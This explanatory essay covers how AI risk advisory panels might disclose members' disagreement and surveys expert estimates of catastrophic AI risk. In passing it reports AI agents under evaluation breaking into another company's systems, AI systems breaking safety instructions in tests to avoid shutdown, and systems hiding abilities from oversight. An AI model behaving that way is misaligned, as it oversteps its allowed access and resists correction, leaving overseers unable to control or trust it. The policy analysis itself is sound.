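# How AI risk advisory bodies can disclose disagreement among their members

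## AI risk advisory bodies and four ways to report disagreement

An AI risk advisory body is a group of experts appointed by a government or an international organisation to assess the risks of artificial intelligence or advise on them. It cannot make binding rules, so its influence comes from what it publishes and what it tells the officials who can. Three large bodies were active by mid-2026: an international panel that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, one at the United Nations and one in the European Union.

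Specialists disagree about advanced AI, most sharply about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. An advisory panel therefore has to decide how to report disagreement among its own members. It can choose wording that avoids the disagreement, state how many members hold each view, name the members who hold each view, or give members' numerical estimates. Each option gives a government different information.

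### Three existing panels

The oldest of the three belongs to the *International AI Safety Report*, a recurring review of research on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and a separate Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback on the drafts. Under the procedures for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

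The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and no one is obliged to act on its findings. It is written for policymakers in general, and the British minister who wrote a foreword to the second edition expected India to showcase it at its AI summit. Its Expert Advisory Panel includes government nominees, and a recorded objection from one of them could easily look like a national position. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, any individual contributor or the chair, although the chair is responsible for it.

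The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more ambitious. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

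The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment, objecting that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour and two against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

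Each year the panel must submit to the Assembly one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter thematic briefs. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that the Assembly created in the same resolution. A preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue first met in Geneva, and the first comprehensive one should follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate, so the effect of any finding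 depends on what individual governments do with it.

In return, the panel has a good deal of freedom. UN officials do not review or approve its findings, whereas governments approve the policymakers' summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and passed a vague resolution instead, so the panel's own chairs have to write its rules of procedure from scratch. At the appointment meeting, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish what they decided.

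The EU's panel is the closest to a regulator. The European Commission set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts under the EU's AI Act and announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair.

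The panel's experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, and the national authorities that apply the Act. They help the Office classify and evaluate models. Unlike the other two panels, they also have the task of alerting the Office to systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and whether humans can still monitor what models do. Each expert has signed a declaration of confidentiality, so a member who wanted to publish a disagreement would first have to find out whether the declaration allows it.

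The three memberships overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel, while Fredrik Heintz, another senior adviser, is on the EU panel. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but it makes agreement among the three panels weaker evidence than agreement among panels with no members in common. It also gives readers one more reason to want to know what the individual members think.

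### Whose disagreement, and what hangs on it

A panel can report disagreement in the field, among AI experts generally, without reporting internal disagreement among its own members, or the reverse. The British procedures of 2024 treat the two separately. Reports should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and a separate rule lets members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still object to a near-final draft have their views noted in it.

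The UN panel's preliminary report describes a dispute among economists in much more detail than any disagreement among the panel's own members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that economists disagree about whether the productivity gains AI brings to single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. The panel explains that forecasts diverge because forecasters assume different things about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks will appear. The report's text represents "a broad consensus" of the panel, and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can infer that some members may reject parts of the report, but not which parts or how many members do.

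The panel may not have a duty to disclose disagreement among its own members. It describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The Assembly did not use that phrase in its resolution, where it asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". On either wording, the duty concerns the state of the science, and the panel could fully meet it without disclosing its own divisions. The case for disclosing them has to rest on their usefulness to the report's readers.

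Reporting disagreement might be useful partly because a panel's output depends more on its members' judgement where evidence is lacking. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. At the same event, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, warned against "investing in fear". Readers could only guess from these remarks how likely either of them thinks a catastrophe is, since a view about tone is compatible with almost any probability.

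Missing evidence is different from disagreement. The UN panel lists several questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics, but its forty members could all agree that nobody knows the answer. They could also be sharply divided on a question with plenty of evidence.

The consequences of disagreement within a panel depend on the panel's purpose. The Safety Report and the UN panel assess evidence. A panel can also recommend policy, as the UN's earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI did in 2024 when it proposed that the UN create a scientific panel. Finally, a panel can trigger action, as the EU's experts can by alerting the AI Office. An alert does not bind the Office, but it brings a specific risk to the attention of people with legal powers.

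A panel that only assesses can leave a disagreement unresolved. In its September brief, the UN panel separated what the Hugging Face incident had shown from possible future developments. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An alert requires a decision, because the panel either sends it or doesn't. A panel of sixty experts needs a rule for turning their views into one decision, so the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) requires the EU panel to adopt rules on voting.

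These roles sometimes overlap. In the press release for the UN brief, panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which most people would call a recommendation, although a personal one. If a panel both assesses and recommends, its members may agree on the assessment but disagree on the recommendations, and a single statement of broad consensus would cover both.

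### The four forms

A *consensus statement* is a single text that a panel issues in the name of all its members, with no count or record of differing views. The UN panel's preliminary report is an example. It includes a disclaimer that members' views may differ, but it does not record any differences.

A *vote tally* is the published number of members for and against a stated proposition, with or without their names. Members must be able to accept or reject the proposition, so whoever words it has some influence over the count. The General Assembly's vote on the UN panel is a tally with names, although the voters were states, not experts. The tally leaves out the voters' reasons. Ukraine abstained, but its delegate supported the creation of the panel and objected to one member, an expert nominated by Russia. Someone who saw only the tally might think Ukraine had doubts about the whole panel.

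A *named dissent* is a published objection that carries the name of the member who makes it. Several dissenting members may instead jointly sign a *minority report*, a reasoned alternative to the panel's text. Or the panel may publish an *unattributed minority view*, which describes what a minority thinks without naming its members, for example in a sentence beginning "some members considered". A dissent gives the reasons that a tally omits, but readers may not know how many other members privately agree with it.

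A *range of estimates* is the published spread of members' individual probabilities for one defined event. The panel must first settle what counts as the event and the date by which it must happen, so that everyone answers the same question. Collecting these probabilities in a structured way is called elicitation. The panel may also combine them into one figure, such as the mean or median, which is called aggregation. If it publishes only that figure, it presents a single collective view and readers cannot see how much members disagree.

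A panel can combine these forms. Before the General Assembly settled on a design for the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed one in which an expert committee would draft the annual report and an advisory council would review it. The council would try to approve the report by consensus and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. It could also add dissenting opinions in footnotes. This procedure covers three of the four forms. A panel could add the fourth, for instance by publishing members' separate probabilities, with or without names, alongside an agreed account of the evidence. The Assembly instead chose a single body of 40 members and left open how it would report disagreement.

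### An invented panel

The four ways to report disagreement are easier to compare fairly if the disagreement itself stays the same. Suppose a panel has 20 members, and each gives a probability for one defined AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Probability of the catastrophe by 2100 | Members who give it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 2 |

This panel is invented, and its figures are round numbers that do not come from a survey of real experts, although such surveys also find wide gaps. All 20 members use the same definition of the catastrophe and the same deadline, so the differences in the table are only about how likely the event is. A real panel cannot assume that its members all have the same event in mind.

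## How far expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ, and why

Estimates in surveys of AI specialists differ at least as widely as those on the invented panel. Most of the figures come from two organisations. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares the forecasts of subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term world events.

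### Surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports AI Impacts' newest survey, though the answers date from December 2024. The team emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. About 10% (2,052) answered, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

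In the survey's best-known question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts also worded the question in other ways. Across three versions, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of respondents estimated the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more, Portfolio reports. On the invented panel, only four of the 20 members give 10% or more.

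Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and their views are unknown. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which announced an earlier round with a 15% response rate, suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. That would push the risk estimates up. According to AI Impacts, the survey probably under-represents staff of the frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues it samples. This may push the estimates down. Several of those staff voiced alarm in public in September 2026, but we don't know how common that alarm is among their colleagues.

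Risk estimates can depend above all on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, which the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered before the talks began. These respondents had chosen to attend. The range of views on an advisory panel likewise depends partly on whom governments pick.

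In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about two points. This doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried in a year, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift among respondents in the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%.

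Estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extreme outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other, according to its own account of its method. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median was 5% in 2016 and 2022, when the question was how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

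Some critics reject the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A leading question could raise everyone's answer, and therefore the average, but it does much less to explain the spread, because the people who answered 0% and the people who answered 100% were asked the same question.

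The same respondents were also unsure of their own views. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as humans were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A vote on whether AI will turn out well would put the two groups on opposite sides, although many of their members' views overlap.

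### Newer studies that ask about other events

FRI's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, on AI timelines and AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years. The survey therefore measures views on one premise of the argument about extinction, but not on extinction itself. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

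The two kinds of forecaster differ by only three years on when AGI will arrive. In 2022 the same two kinds of forecaster gave very different estimates of extinction risk, and if they still do, the difference in timing cannot be the main reason.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures for a much broader class of harm. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic by causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

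In a small poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Because the poll asked for words instead of probabilities, its results give little information about how far the researchers' estimates differ. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% and someone who thinks it is 40% could both choose "somewhat plausible".

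### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. They estimated, among other things, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

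| Survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

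The medians conceal most of the variation. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the others, answers ranged from below one in a million at the fifth percentile to 37% at the 95th. These people had the same definition and deadline, and they had spent months exchanging arguments.

A single summary figure can also hide the gap between the groups. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade magazine IDM, gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%. That was the AI experts' median. The article does not mention that the superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, put the chance at about an eighth of that.

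The tournament also asked about events that would happen soon enough to check, and in September 2025 FRI compared those forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on a set of benchmarks, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had given them roughly 25%.

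The benchmark results are evidence against only some of the superforecasters' beliefs. A superforecaster who gave a low chance of extinction because they expected AI to improve slowly now has a good reason to raise the estimate. Others may have expected people to keep control of AI however fast it improved, or thought it nearly impossible to kill everyone. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about either belief.

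### Sceptics and concerned experts argue it out

FRI next tried to find out what the two sides disagreed about. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute carry out together. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, of whom 11 were "concerned" experts in the field and 11 were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

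Over the following weeks, the participants read background material and answered one another's arguments, typically spending dozens of hours each. They also worked together to find cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates of the long-term risk as much as possible.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from about 25% to 20%. The final medians were still more than 150 times apart. The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

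One of the strongest cruxes was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by about 5% on average, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. A reader of FRI's post on the study pointed out that one of the crux's criteria, breaking into secure private computing clusters, was much harder to meet than the others. If the criteria vary that much in difficulty, the two sides could agree on what an AI system had done but not on whether it had met the test.

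A good crux can still leave people's estimates far apart. In an invented example with two participants, Anna puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks the evaluators have a 50% chance of finding the dangerous ability, and she would raise her estimate to 25% if they did and lower it to 15% if they did not. Ben's estimate is 0.12%. He thinks the evaluators have a 10% chance of finding the ability, and he would move to 0.3% if they did and 0.1% if they did not. Both are consistent, because each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by the chance they give each result.

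If the evaluators do find the ability, Ben's estimate more than doubles. But the gap between his estimate and Anna's grows from about 20 percentage points to almost 25, because hers rises by more points. Evidence that supports the concerned side can therefore widen the gap in percentage points even when both sides update sensibly.

The size of the starting gap also determines how much evidence it would take to close it. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and an estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To move to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. An argument in a discussion forum is rarely that strong, and participants who have already heard the main arguments have probably taken them into account.

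The journalist Dylan Matthews argued, in a passage that Ethical Psychology reposted, that the sceptics were not simply short of information. If missing information or a lack of contact with opposing views explained the dispute, so much exposure to both should have changed people's views much more. The argument is persuasive for these participants, but there were only 22 of them, recruited because they disagreed, so it is weaker evidence about experts in general.

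The two groups' estimates were closer over a longer period. The concerned group put a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, on AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which is surprising because the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about one in a thousand. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about speed, with sceptics expecting AI to become dangerous much later. But the thousand-year question also included outcomes milder than extinction, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the longer deadline.

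In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested a rival explanation, lack of knowledge. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

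People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the pattern Field found even if ignorance did not cause complacency. FRI's study is closer to an experiment, because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views. But those sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, whereas Field surveyed AI specialists, so learning more about the arguments might still change some researchers' minds.

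### Five causes of disagreement

Panel members might give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe because they define catastrophe differently, read the evidence differently, start from different assumptions, expect different reactions from governments and companies, or hold different values. Further evidence could settle only some of these disagreements.

#### Definitions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, but without a deadline. One person could hold both estimates, since a risk can be 10% over ten years and 50% over all time.

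*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the lack of deadlines and varying meanings of "doom" among the reasons experts' figures are hard to compare. A panel can clear up these differences without new evidence. But experts can still disagree when they share a definition, as the tournament showed.

#### Readings of the evidence

Experts who agree on which event they are estimating may still disagree about what the data imply. A current example is whether AI will start to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic researchers' estimate that an AI model had made them about four times as productive, and warns that the figure is probably too high. One panel member could take the estimate as a sign that acceleration has begun, while another could dismiss it because people are bad at judging their own productivity.

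Measurement could narrow this kind of disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether software improvements alone could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress, which happened in 49% of simulations. The rate at which AI research gets more output from the same computing power accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other factors combined. Two people who disagree about this rate have a crux in the strict sense, and better data from AI companies could resolve it.

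Experts also disagree about biological risks. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the complications of laboratory work make failure more likely, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Experiments could test how much AI helps people with the laboratory steps, but not what a far more capable system would do, which is part of the dispute.

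#### Starting assumptions

Experts also differ in what they believe before they look at specific evidence. Many sceptics start from base rates. They reason that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a claim that one will do so this century needs very strong support. Concerned experts tend to start from what is new about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said in September 2026 that "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

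Equally qualified people can disagree widely about the same argument. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers judged how likely it was that an argument that AI would rapidly accelerate technological progress once it could do most research was broadly correct. Their answers were spread almost evenly, with 12% choosing "quite likely", 26% choosing "quite unlikely", and the rest in between (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

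Moderate differences can also compound. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks a person's estimate into component probabilities. In a simplified example of this approach, a catastrophe occurs only if four steps all happen. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at 41%, while someone who gives each step 30% arrives at 0.8%. Their estimates differ by less than a factor of three on each step but by a factor of about fifty on the result. A panel that publishes only the final figures would hide how moderate the differences on each step were and which step was most in dispute.

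Evidence does affect starting assumptions, but slowly, and the most decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Near-term cruxes partly meet that standard, because they could produce evidence against either side within a few years. But even the best cruxes in FRI's study had a weak effect, which suggests that most of the disagreement would remain after they were resolved.

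#### Expectations about the human response

Estimates differ in whether they assume that people will act to reduce the risk. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there were no regulation and no coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Someone who agreed with him about that scenario but expected strong regulation would give a much lower overall figure.

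Suppose two members agree that the risk is 20% without effective controls and 2% with them. If one thinks controls are 90% likely and the other thinks they are only 10% likely, their overall estimates will be 3.8% and 18.2%. Since they agree about the technology, the gap comes entirely from their disagreement about politics, a subject on which a panel of computer scientists may have no special expertise.

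A panel can find out how much its members' estimates depend on controls by asking for two probabilities, one with controls and one without. In a similar exercise in the Delphi study, experts' estimates fell for all 24 risks when they assumed cost-effective measures to reduce them, but five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe, according to IDM. Evidence about past regulation can help a little in predicting what governments will do. A single unconditional forecast is awkward because the panel's own advice may affect what governments do. If they act on a frightening estimate, it may turn out too high because they acted.

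#### Values

Values can affect what people count as a catastrophe, though they should not change anyone's estimate of a clearly defined event. Two people who picture the same future, in which AI systems run the world and treat people well, could answer the survey differently because whether that future would be a "permanent and severe disempowerment" is partly a moral question.

Values matter more once a panel moves from assessing risk to making recommendations. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers chose the global pace of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Some of this difference must come from different estimates of the risk. But two people who both put extinction at 5% could still disagree about the pace, because one gives more weight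 to the diseases AI might cure and the other to the people who would die if it went wrong. No experiment could settle that disagreement, and a table of members' probabilities would not show it, because both people would be listed at 5%.

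## Consensus-only statements

If some members of a panel estimate a risk at 0.1% and others at 50%, the panel can omit this disagreement by issuing a consensus statement. The UN panel used a consensus statement for its Preliminary Report of July 2026, and its co-chairs have publicly described their process.

### How forty people settled on one text

Most of this account comes from the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly session on 19 June. The panel divided itself into seven thematic working groups, and members ranked the ones they wanted to join. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. The whole panel met online every week and in person once, for three days in Madrid in April. A smaller editorial group,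 with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions about the text. Ressa later said they wrote the report in about a month and a half.

In a process like this, one member drafts a sentence, another objects, and they look for wording both can accept. Finding better evidence might take months, so a panel with a deadline will often weaken a verb, drop a number or delete the sentence, which takes minutes. Ressa told the Assembly that "consensus has a cost", that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring more evidence for contested findings ties the burden of proof to the number of colleagues who object, and a well-supported finding can still have several opponents.

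In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that they tried to hold up the whole report. They agreed on a final sign-off, in which each member could read the full text and accept or refuse it, and the report would state any disagreement at the end. According to Bengio, nobody used the option, and no member could veto the majority's view.

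The last element is a general disclaimer. Besides claiming a broad consensus, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous", and it seems to come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the United Nations' earlier High-Level Advisory Body, which contains a nearly identical disclaimer with the same word. That body claimed a "majority consensus", and the new panel claims a "broad" one. The change might mean that the new panel agreed more widely, or it might only be a difference in wording.

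The co-chairs have also described the threshold differently. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had said that seeking consensus sometimes meant discussing what a sufficient majority agreed on. If Ressa's description is literally true, the panel had little need for its disclaimer, whereas Bengio's would mean that some members do not support some sentences. The disclaimer is consistent with both accounts, because a panel can say that no member is expected to endorse every point even if all forty do.

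### Loss of control in the UN report

The UN panel's passages on loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or stop AI systems) are a good place to look for differences among its members.

In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first examples are of novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation or biotechnology. It then states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It adds that AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

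The panel goes further in a later section on agents. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency, and that current oversight could miss a system that hides its abilities or intentions. It also notes that companies use AI to write much of their code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely. The panel ends the section by calling for liability, oversight and incident-reporting rules to keep society from deploying systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

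These are strong statements for a panel of forty to make jointly, but none of them defines a catastrophe or gives a probability or a deadline. "Grows significantly" gives no starting point, so it would be true of a risk that went from 0.01% to 0.1% and of one that went from 10% to 30%. The panel does not mention human extinction or report that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. The one phrase that hints at divided opinion, "some forecasters", concerns the speed of progress. Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, though the list is presented as a set of examples, so the omission may be an accident.

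The panel reports disagreement about productivity far more fully. It gives both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years and a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a study that collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, and gives the median for the United States. In a footnote, it adds that most of the disagreement in that study remains among people who assume the same rate of AI progress.

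The panel therefore knew how to report a split, and it had comparable material on catastrophe. The 2023 AI Impacts survey and FRI's tournament had both been public for at least two years. The panel did not explain in the report why it left these results out. Perhaps the members distrusted surveys with low response rates or could not agree on how to present the results.

Some internal difference becomes visible outside the report, in statements showing that at least two members wanted to say more than the common text does. On the day of the launch, the co-chairs published their own joint message, which said that the race for competitive advantage was leading the world into "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports. In the United Nations press release, Ressa called the risks to societies,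 to security and "to our species" too high.

Ressa explained the difference by calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is how a concerned member might see it, but a member who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely might regard the same passages as the most they could accept. Ressa told the Assembly that the members' debate ranged from risks to opportunities, with a strong voice from the developing world for the opportunities.

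Some outside readers think the UN panel's preliminary report leans towards alarm. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They note that these emphases match the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or the make-up of the panel. They ask the panel to publish what level of agreement it counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether compromise moved the text towards alarm or away from it.

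At the launch, Bengio also described a disagreement in the field that the report leaves out. Some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, a view for which he sees no evidence, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. He said economists disagree about AI largely because they picture different futures for it. The panel's list of possible trajectories in the report runs from early agents doing real tasks to self-improving agents in the long term, and includes none in which progress stalls. Including Bengio's few sentences in the report would have shown governments a key source of disagreement, and all forty members could probably have signed them.

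### Agreement about where experts disagree

All the members of a panel can sign a description of a dispute among experts, whichever side they take. The description states the competing positions and, ideally, what each one depends on.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses this method often. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that economists disagree about the size of future effects. Some expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, and others expect widespread automation to push down employment and wages. On loss of control, they write that views in the field range from finding such scenarios implausible to considering them likely enough, given how bad they would be, to need attention now. In the interim edition of May 2024, the contributors also acknowledged that they themselves still disagreed on several questions, large and small, but did not say who disagreed with whom.

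A minister who reads such a passage learns that the question is open, and so cannot honestly claim that scientists have settled it either way. If the writers also explain why the camps disagree, the minister learns what evidence to ask for. This is much more useful than the UN panel's silence on the subject.

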